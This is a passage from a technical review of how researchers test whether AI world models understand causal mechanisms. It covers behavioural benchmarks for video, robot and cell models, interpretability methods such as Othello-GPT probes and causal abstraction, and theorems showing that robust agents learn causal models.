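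Posner and colleagues take the results as evidence that cell models have not captured the causes of gene regulation. They also cite an analysis of attention patterns inside two of the models, which reflected the genes that tend to be active together rather than the genes that control each other. This fits the behavioural results, but a tie with the additive baseline is weak evidence by itself. If most pairs of genes act separately, the additive baseline is close to the truth and even a perfect model could hardly beat it. The most informative pairs are those for which adding the effects gives the wrong answer.

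### Physics in generated video

Video models start at a disadvantage because they usually learn from recordings without acting. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed et al., 2026) points out that such a model cannot observe the effects of an intervention, as a child playing with toys can. The paper's benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares generated videos with films of 66 real experiments.

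*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that 69 of its 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Correcting these problems and the scoring considerably changed the ranking of six models. The top model fell to third, and the fourth-placed model fell to last. Older rankings on the benchmark are therefore unreliable.

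Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, published measurements of eight models in October 2026. They gave each model a starting image and a description for 40 experiments, and measured whether the resulting videos obeyed the relevant law. Many of the tests need no scale or clock. For two pendulums with lengths L₁ and L₂ and periods T₁ and T₂,

(T₁/T₂)² = L₁/L₂

so a pendulum four times as long should take twice as long to swing, whether the lengths are in pixels or metres. Correct animations made by the researchers scored 97.5 out of 100 on the physical measurements, which suggests that the measurements work at least on simple scenes.

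The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 overall. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. On free fall, the average score was only 27, although every video was visually consistent enough to count. Visual consistency alone can contribute up to 15 points.

Two experiments with melting ice are especially relevant to mechanisms. When plain floating ice melts, the water level stays the same, and Seedance 2.5 scored 96 on this test. If the ice contains a stone, the level should fall as the ice melts. A 270-gram stone of ordinary rock displaces 270 cubic centimetres of water while the ice holds it up, but only about 100 once it has sunk. Seedance 2.5 scored 15 on this second test, all for visual consistency and none for physics, and the other seven models scored less. We would expect this result from a model that had learned that melting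 ice doesn't change the water level, but hadn't learned why. The zero for physics could also have other causes, such as a stone that never sank in the video.

Visual tests of this kind mostly examine one video at a time. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of videos. They simulated 50 scenes with chains of collisions, then removed, moved or resized an object or changed its mass, and simulated each scene again. A good model should change the motion that depends on the object and keep the rest. Li and colleagues scored the changed and unchanged motion separately, by how much the areas of motion in the generated and simulated videos overlapped, with 1 for a perfect match. Nine openly available models did poorly on the changed motion, and the best scores for the unchanged motion were only about 0.25 to 0.30.

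Overlap is a harsh measure for chains of collisions, because a small early difference can change everything that follows. Many of the videos also failed before causal knowledge could matter. In a sample of 90 videos, Li and colleagues found that about 76 first went wrong because objects did not stay consistent or an expected event never happened. If the first domino never falls, we learn little from the video about what the model would predict for the tenth.

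Another useful test varies one quantity across a range. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, asked three older open models for videos of a thrown object under different strengths of gravity and measured the object's acceleration. With one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in generation), CogVideoX produced an acceleration of about 11.4 metres per second squared whether asked for 5 or 15. With another seed it produced about 7.1. Averaging over the two seeds would have hidden the failure, because the result, 9.25, is close to the Earth's 9.8.

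### Models that respond to actions

Robots need models that predict the results of their actions. *WorldOracle* (2026) gave seven such models the starting view and the recorded actions of real robots, then compared their predictions with what happened. Some accurately reproduced the movement of the robot's arm but got the movement of the objects wrong. Models that made good short-term predictions did not reliably make good long-term ones. *WMEval* (2026) ran the same actions in a game engine and in the world model being tested, compared the results, and found considerable room for improvement in areas that visual scores miss.

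Most general benchmarks mainly test whether a model carries out an instruction, according to *WorldExam* (2026). This can reward the wrong behaviour. If a robot's gripper closes beside a cup, an accurate model predicts that the cup stays on the table, even if the instruction was to lift it. MiraBench, a benchmark described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), includes actions that should fail. A model that predicts plausible successes for these actions would mislead any robot that used it to plan.

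The field has no standard test for world models. Science and Technology Daily reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence examined 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots and related systems, and found that the benchmarks were fragmented and that some developers tested their own products. The academy released its own evaluation system on 24 November 2026. Models also change faster than the tests. Google DeepMind released Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October, three weeks after the date on Gao and colleagues' paper.

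### What passing and failing can establish

The inductive bias probe needs a postulated world model to compare the network with, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses would fail a test for Newton's forces, and the failure alone would not reveal that it had learned the ellipses. Tests against recorded outcomes, like those on genes and robots, need no postulated model, but they reveal less about what a failing model has learned instead.

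Passing a test is evidence only about the kinds of intervention the test included. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen what-if questions without an error, we can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1 in 100 questions of that kind wrong. (For n questions, the limit is about 3/n.) If all 300 questions were about furnace settings and weather, the result is not evidence that the model can predict what happens when a fan breaks.

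A model can fail a test because of how the test is set up. In the inductive bias probe, for example, the scores depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85.

The probe can also fail to detect what a network has learned. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored as well as the trained one on R-IB (0.71 against 0.70) and better on D-IB (0.84 against 0.62). But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so training on games had taught it something useful about the board. Across the different kinds of network, though, better probe scores did go with better results on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, so the probe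 measures something relevant.

### A test protocol

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing a world model's behaviour, which the heated house can illustrate.

1. State the claim, including its range and level of detail. For example: the model predicts the indoor temperature for outdoor temperatures from −10 to 10 and heating from 0 to 30, but does not cover faults inside the furnace.
2. Write down simple rivals and find settings where they disagree. With outdoor temperatures of −10, 0 and 10 and heating of 0, 10, 20 and 30, there are 12 combinations. The three rules for the house agree on three of them and give three different answers on the other nine.
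3. Carry out the interventions on the real system or a trusted simulator, including some that should fail. Do each one twice, because the difference between repeats limits how well any model can score. Keep whole combinations out of the training data, so that the model cannot have memorised the answers.
4. Run the model in pairs from the same starting point and with the same random seed, changing one thing. Score separately whether the affected quantities changed correctly and whether the others stayed the same. Turning up the furnace should warm the house and leave the weather alone.
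5. Vary one quantity over its range and calculate, for each seed, how much the prediction changes per unit. For heating, the true rule gives 1, the constant gives 0 and T = 40 − O − H gives −1.
6. Change one rule and give the model a few examples of the result. With a window open, the heat balance becomes T = O + H/2. A modular model should then predict the temperature at new furnace settings and with a different thermostat, without relearning how the thermostats work. If the claim extends to the parts of the furnace, break the fan as well.
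7. Check that different predictions from the same starting point fit the same hidden facts, an idea that *OneWorld* (2026) applies to video models. If the prediction for low heating implies that half the heat escapes through the window and the prediction for high heating implies that none does, the model has no consistent account of the window.
8. Test the test. The real outcomes should score almost perfectly when they go through the same measurements, and predictions matched with the wrong settings should score badly. If the test uses fine-tuning, fine-tune a second network of the same design that is known to use the right variables. If that one fails too, the problem is in the fine-tuning.
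9. Report the results for each kind of intervention next to those of the simple rivals, with the number of trials and the model's version and date. Rädsch and colleagues found that OpenAI's video model Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than it had in October 2025, so even a score for a named product can go out of date.

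## Testing a world model by looking inside it

Suppose two networks both give the right indoor temperature for all twelve combinations of weather and heating in a behavioural test. One adds the number for the weather to the number for the heating, and the other copies the answer from the most similar case in its training data. They will eventually answer new questions differently, but until then a researcher can only tell them apart by looking at how they compute their answers. The fourth condition for understanding a mechanism concerns this computation, because it requires the system to use its variables and mechanisms to produce its own answers.

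Finding the right variables inside a network does not show that it understands the mechanism, because a network can store the weather and the heating perfectly, never use them, and always output 20.

### Reading a variable and changing it

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read some quantity off a network's internal activity. To find out whether the network uses that quantity, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activity that carries it, then check whether the network's answers change as the mechanism implies. According to Freeborn, probes mainly support the claim that the information is present, while interventions mainly support the claim that behaviour depends on it.

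Suppose the house's furnace is off, it is 5 degrees outdoors, and a researcher changes the network's record of the outdoor temperature from 5 to 8. A network that uses T = O + H should then predict an indoor temperature of 8. If the thermostat is running, the same change should leave the predicted indoor temperature at 20 and lower the predicted heat from 15 to 12. An unchanged indoor temperature is therefore evidence against the network using the right mechanism in the first case and evidence for it in the second, so the researcher needs to specify the mechanism before making the change.

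A probe can mislead even about what a network stores. A powerful probe may itself compute the quantity from other information in the network. A probe may also read the wrong quantity. In the ordinary records of the house, O always equals 20 − H, so a probe trained on those records to find the outdoor temperature might be reading the heat instead. Only data from days when someone overrides the thermostat can distinguish the two.

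### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, the network that learned from lists of moves and developed an internal record of the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

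Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best point in the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network, which is possible in principle because the moves determine the board. But the same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so training had made the board much easier to read.

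To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, they adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers because later layers partly restored the original disc. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves omitted, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is stronger evidence because those boards could not have appeared in training.

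Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc recorded as "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's turn, and a weighted sum cannot reverse the meaning of one signal according to another. When the probes looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, linear ones were right about up to 99.6% of squares. Editing the board also became simpler:

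x′ = x + αp

Here x is the network's activity at some layer, p is the direction that the probe associates with, say, "mine", and α sets the size of the push. Pushing the activity this way gave 0.10 errors on average, about as good as the earlier method.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one set of rules. Editing a network's representation of the board in one game with a direction that a probe had found for another worked almost as well as using the first game's own direction. This held even when the two directions were only moderately similar, so comparing directions alone would have understated how much the representations had in common.

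How the network gets from the board to its moves is messier. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short lists of conditions accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Some neurons, for example, respond when a particular square becomes legal along a diagonal. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern, the probability of the move it made legal fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, for squares away from the centre. When the same square was legal because of a different pattern, this happened in 8% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what their descriptions imply, but the probability of the targeted move usually didn't fall that far, so something else in the network also supports it.

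Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. In the second half of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal late in a game. Editing the network's internal board still changed its late-game moves, with 0.112 errors on average. Othello-GPT has separable variables for the squares and uses them alongside other methods. It does less well on modularity, because a single change to the rules, such as no longer capturing along diagonals, would probably require changing many neurons.

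### Causal abstraction

Changing one disc tests one variable. Researchers who want to know whether a network carries out a whole algorithm use a stricter idea, causal abstraction: a relation in which interventions on a coarse model match interventions on a finer system. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, build on a definition by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Let A be the algorithm, written as a structural causal model without noise, and N the network. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and every state of the algorithm must correspond to at least one state of the network. A second map ω, which follows from τ, translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

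τ(N(x, I)) = A(x, ω(I))

for every input x and every intervention I that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In other words, it makes no difference whether a researcher intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and carries it out in the algorithm.

Take a network that adds three numbers a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. To test this, run the network on (1, 2, 3), where S is 3 and the answer is 6. Then run it on (5, 1, 8), where S is 6. Finally, run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the part of its activity that should hold S with the activity from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the answer will be 6 + 3 = 9.

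Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, one holding a + b and the other c, and adds them to get its output. Swapping in the first neuron's value gives 9, as predicted. If the network instead computed b + c first, the corresponding swap would give 1 + 9 = 10. No choice of neurons produces 10, since swapping the second gives 11 and swapping both gives 14. The test has confirmed the first algorithm and ruled out the second, even though both give the same sums.

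In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ to re-express a layer's activity in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back with φ⁻¹. They rarely know the right coordinates in advance, so they train φ to make the network's answer after a swap match the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps for which the two answers match.

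### Too many explanations

If the network has three hidden neurons that only copy a, b and c, and the output adds all three at once, the swaps give the following results.

| Sum swapped in from (5, 1, 8) | Algorithm's answer | Network with neurons a + b and c | Network with neurons a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| b + c | 10 | No matching part | 10 |
| a + c | 15 | No matching part | 15 |

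The second network passes the test for all three algorithms because a researcher can always treat two of its neurons together as holding their sum. Yet the network never adds two of the numbers before the third. Passing the test shows that the network behaves as if it had an intermediate sum, and here three incompatible accounts of that sum fit equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such cases are in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested both algorithms on one network with two hidden layers of three neurons and found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm. They also searched in the opposite order, first finding parts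 of the network that could do the task alone and then looking for ways to interpret those parts as logic gates. They found 85 parts with perfect accuracy and an average of 536 valid interpretations per part.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number found by the second method was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Variety also helped with the houses, where different controllers favoured the true heat balance. These are toy networks, but the problem persisted in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked.

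Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm to any network if five assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as with text. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every layer must be able to lead to every output. The algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task. The match is possible because the map does the computing that the researcher credits to the network. It can identify the input from a layer's activity, work out what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and choose activity that leads to that answer.

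The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one task, two people find something, one of them gives it to the other, and a language model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, it perfectly matched language models whose connections were random and untrained, so a network that has learned nothing can score 100% on this test.

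### Restricting the maps and comparing explanations

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, as it should in a sensible test. But they admit that they cannot justify the restriction formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. The restriction can also cause a test to miss a representation that the model has. A researcher who looked only for linear records of black and white discs in Othello-GPT would have concluded that it had no good record of the board.

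Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on other names, its score was low. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs seems the better remedy because it requires no assumption about how the network encodes its variables. It does not help with the three copied numbers, because all three explanations work for any input.

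For cases like that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose criteria from the philosophy of science. They start from a real dispute in which two research teams gave inconsistent explanations of the same network. Among the virtues they consider most important are simplicity, success on data that were unavailable when someone devised the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

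hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. Applied to the network that copies its inputs, this counts against all three intermediate sums. Deleting the sum leaves "add a, b and c", which predicts the results just as well and is less complex.

Simplicity is less decisive in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. A companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds the more direct requirement that an explanation should match the network's intermediate activity at each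 layer as well as its outputs. This requirement also favours "add all three", since no layer of the copying network holds a sum of two numbers.

Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what people want from them. All three explanations of the copying network correctly predict what happens when someone swaps its neurons, so anyone who only wants to control its output can use whichever is convenient. An engineer who wanted to reuse a + b for a second task would care about the difference, because only the first network has already computed it.

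This is the problem of hidden variables again, but the observation is now a layer's activity instead of an image, and the hidden variables are the concepts the network uses. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, point out that nothing guarantees that these features are unique. They adapt an identifiability proof from causal representation learning, which shows that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale if the concepts influence one another sparsely and vary enough. Their proof for language models also assumes that all relations are linear, which they accept is only an approximation.

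Researchers can set any neuron in a network to any value and repeat the experiment exactly, which they can't do with a physical system like the weather. But single neurons rarely correspond to the variables of interest. To change one concept and hold the others still, researchers must already know how the network represents those concepts, which is what they are trying to find out.

### Proteins and cells

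When a network is trained on scientific data, these methods can reveal something about the world outside it. Posner and colleagues describe studies that applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Some of the features matched things biologists already knew, such as binding sites, where other molecules attach to a protein, and recurring structural motifs. This is a promising sign for the first condition, separable variables. But it is the kind of evidence a probe provides, and a feature that marks binding sites need not be part of an explanation of why molecules bind there.

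The results for single-cell models were less encouraging, because attention patterns in Geneformer and scGPT tracked co-expression (genes being active together) rather than regulation (one gene controlling another). Suppose gene R switches on genes A and B. A and B then rise and fall together, so the level of one predicts the level of the other. Switching off R lowers both, but switching off A doesn't change B. A model that links A with B can therefore fill in missing measurements well and still wrongly predict that switching off A would lower B.

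Attention is only one component of these networks, so they could store knowledge of regulation elsewhere, but their poor results in the behavioural tests are evidence against that.

Even the success with ESM-2 depended on outside knowledge. Researchers could recognise the binding sites only because biologists had already catalogued them. A feature that matched nothing in the catalogue might be a discovery or an accident of training, and someone would have to experiment on real proteins to find out.

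### From a location to a mechanism

Many studies stop once they have found a component that affects the output. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that finding such a component doesn't reveal the mechanism, because it doesn't show what the component does. They cite experiments that traced language models' recall of facts to certain middle layers, but researchers could not reliably use those results to choose where to edit a fact. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain regions were involved in speech, but the regions' functions became clearer only after researchers proposed the steps that processing speech requires.

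Williams and colleagues also ask for organised parts whose interactions produce the behaviour. This is what philosophers mean by "mechanism", and it is close to the third condition. They accept explanations at several levels, and they treat features the same way. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrow ones, depending on the researcher's settings, and Williams and colleagues would choose between these decompositions by how well each supports prediction and intervention. Accepting several explanations makes sense when they describe the same process in more or less detail, as with a neuron's firing and the ion channels behind it. It helps less with Méloux and colleagues' networks, where the rival explanations had the same purpose and level of detail.

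Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that studying behaviour is a poor substitute for looking inside. Behaviour shows what needs explaining, and a system's errors can point to a particular algorithm. If a network's predictions for the house are always off by half the heat when a window is open, a researcher knows to look for a heat balance that ignores the window.

### When inside and behavioural tests agree

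An internal test compares a network with a proposed algorithm, not with the network's surroundings. A network that computes T = 40 − O − H, the false rule that fits the thermostat's records, could pass a causal abstraction test for that rule perfectly. The test would show which equation the network uses, but a researcher could discover that the equation is wrong by switching off a real furnace.

When a network passes both kinds of test for T = O + H, the results complement each other. The behavioural test shows that the equation is true of the house. The internal test gives a reason to expect correct answers for untried combinations of weather and heating, because addition works for any two numbers, while a store of similar cases does not. That expectation holds only while the addition controls the output. A network might add in mild weather and use a shortcut in a cold spell, much as Othello-GPT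 seems to change methods late in a game. Researchers therefore have to repeat the internal test across the conditions they care about, as does anyone who wants to use a probe as a monitor.

Disagreement between the tests is also informative. If a network answers correctly but researchers can't find the variable inside it, the network may use a different mechanism, or they may have looked for the wrong variable, as happened with the black and white discs. A network that has the variable but answers incorrectly may use it for some purposes and not for others. Othello may be an example, since editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, but another transformer trained on the game did poorly on the inductive bias probe.

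## Whether capable agents must learn causal models

Behavioural and internal tests examine one network at a time, whereas a proof that every sufficiently capable agent has learned a causal model would apply to such agents whatever their design. The best-known attempt at one is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often take it to mean that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, but Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that it establishes only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function can be constant. For example, if the temperature outdoors is always 5 degrees, a furnace that always warms a house by 15 degrees keeps it at exactly 20, and the furnace would count as a model of the house.

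The stuck furnace does badly as soon as the weather changes. Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to keep doing well after its surroundings change.

### Decisions under changed conditions

In their setting, an agent makes one decision and receives a utility U that depends on the decision and on variables in its environment, some of which it may observe before deciding. The variables form a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The decision does not affect the variables that matter for the utility, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease a patient has. There must also be no single policy, or rule for choosing, that is best under all conditions, because an agent could then always do well without knowing anything.

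The agent's regret is the utility that it loses on average by following its own policy π instead of the best policy π*:

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π]

The distribution shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to 0, adding 3 or swapping true and false. A mixture carries out one of several local interventions, each with a stated probability. The agent knows which mixture applies but must choose without further training. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must judge their risks without first experimenting on them.

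According to the theorem, for almost all such problems, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affects which decision is best.

The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives an intuitive explanation. To control the utility under all these changes, an agent must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

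### The point where the agent switches

Suppose a fan blows warm air into a room, and a researcher wants to find out from an agent's choices whether the fan affects the room's temperature. The agent bets that the room is "warm" or "cold", scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The room is cold 70% of the time with the fan off and 10% of the time with it on. (The probabilities come from an example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025).) The agent knows these probabilities, but the researcher knows only the scoring rule.

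1. The researcher tells the agent that someone has switched the fan off. The agent bets "cold".
2. The researcher looks for a change that would reverse the bet. If someone warms the room directly with a portable heater, "warm" is always right.
3. The researcher combines the two. With probability q someone switches the fan off, and otherwise someone warms the room. Betting "cold" now scores 0.7q on average, and betting "warm" scores 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.
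4. The researcher raises q from 0 to 1. The agent switches from "warm" to "cold" when the two scores are equal, at q = 5/7.
5. If p is the unknown chance of a cold room with the fan off, the switch must come where pq = 1 − pq. So p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

The researcher then repeats the procedure with the fan forced on, mixing this intervention with one that cools the room directly. The agent switches at q = 5/9, which implies that the room is cold 10% of the time when the fan is forced on. Since setting the fan changes the chance of a cold room from 70% to 10%, the fan affects the room. If the fan had been an indicator light with no effect on the room, the agent would have switched at the same point both times.

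In general, let Δ₀ be the advantage of one decision over another under the change that favours it, and Δ₁ its advantage, a negative number, under the change being studied. The switch comes at

q = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₀)

The advantage of "warm" is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 with the fan off and 1 in the heated room, which again gives 1/1.4 = 5/7. For longer causal chains, the researcher starts with the utility's direct causes and works upstream, holding the variables off the chain fixed so that each step has only one unknown.

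An imperfect agent makes the answers less precise. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79 when the fan is off, so the researcher's estimate of the chance of a cold room could be anything from 0.64 to 0.78. With the fan on, it could be anything from 0 to 0.18. These ranges don't overlap, so the fan's influence is still visible, but an influence that lowered the chance only from 0.70 to 0.65 could go unnoticed. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and that the recovered graph may omit weak influences but never includes false ones. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret under any such shift.

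They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables. When the agent's regret could be as much as 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options, the method still found the right causal structure about 90% of the time. However, they simulated the agents by calculating the best choices and adding errors, so the experiment shows that the method works, but not that training produces such agents.

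### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the state completely and get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state.

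The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and they can offer alternatives. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. (In this theorem δ is a relative failure rate, not a loss of utility.)

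Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. A researcher gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- blink its light, then push the closed door 100 times and have it open at most k times
- beep, then push the closed door 100 times and have it open more than k times

The robot's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. When k is small, the door will probably open more than k times, so a perfect robot beeps. As the researcher raises k, the robot switches to blinking at k = 30, the median number of openings. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the transition probability, 0.3. The researcher needs to observe only the robot's choices, not its internal activity.

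For less than perfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the extracted estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201, because each push takes two steps and the signal takes one. At that depth, the bound on the error is 0.046 for a perfect robot and 0.065 for one that succeeds only half as often as the best possible robot. Even an agent that is far from optimal must therefore have learned a lot if it can handle long goals.

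The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a push breaks the door one time in a thousand, the error for a perfect robot could be as large as 0.003, three times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of this length without having learned that pushing the door sometimes breaks it.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not learn transition probabilities. A robot trying to open a door on its next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a rough estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

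They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on different amounts of experience. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for extraction to work in practice, at least in small environments. A robot in a kitchen faces far more than 20 states, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable extraction methods to future work.

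If the robot wrongly believed that a push opened the door 60% of the time and planned accordingly, it would switch at k = 60. The method would then recover the robot's belief instead of the true rate. Richens and colleagues show that the same error bound holds for this belief if the agent is competent when judged by its own model.

### Actions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent cannot affect the variables its utility depends on, which rules out most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. In one example, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler. It gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some for using the sprinkler, and the month affects both the chance of rain and the agent's decision.

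The extension in their workshop paper requires the researcher to already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. For the sprinkler, this means knowing in advance how sprinkling and rain wet the grass. The researcher can then infer the rest, such as how the month affects rain, from the agent's choices. The agent must also be optimal under every shift, though Ceriscioli and Mohan were working on a version for imperfect agents.

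The same method applies to agents that make a series of decisions without seeing the whole state, and one robust agent can be enough to recover a causal model that several agents share. But the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. One term is b²ⁿ for n variables with b values each, which is about a trillion for 20 yes-or-no variables.

### Whether an extractable model amounts to understanding

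Richens and Everitt conclude that a controller cannot be robust unless it "understands" the system it controls, by which they mean that it has learned a causal model of the system. It is less clear whether such a controller understands mechanisms in the fuller sense.

One objection is that both theorems take the right variables as given. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the researcher knows the variables and describes every shift in terms of them. In the theorem about goals, the agent sees the complete state. Neither theorem explains how an agent could identify variables such as fans and rooms from pixels. Richens and Everitt can reply that the agent need not observe all the variables. In their proof, it can choose well without seeing the room or the fan, and its choices still reveal how one affects the other. This shows that the agent has information about hidden variables, but not that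 it discovered them or represents them separately.

A related worry is that someone tells the agent which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt answer that this makes its task easier, because an agent that has to work out the shift for itself needs all the same knowledge. The logic is sound, but doing well under every shift becomes very demanding when the agent isn't told which one has occurred. If it gets no clue about whether the fan is off, no amount of causal knowledge will let it bet well in every case.

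Two papers consider agents without this help. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks the probabilities of different shifts as well as different states. The planner represents shifts as interventions on a causal model. This illustrates how such a model helps with an unknown shift, but doesn't show that every agent must have one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that see only their own history, with no label for the task or the environment. Such an agent's memory has to contain any information about the world that distinguishes one environment from another. This result bears more directly on what an agent represents.

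The theorem about goals is also limited because a transition model need not be modular. Suppose that every minute a pump and its warning lamp are either both on or both off, with equal probability, and that the agent cannot affect the lamp alone. The running pump might light the lamp, or current through the lamp might start the pump. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent that knows them can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which is true. But if someone unscrews the lamp, the pump keeps running in the first case and stops in the second.

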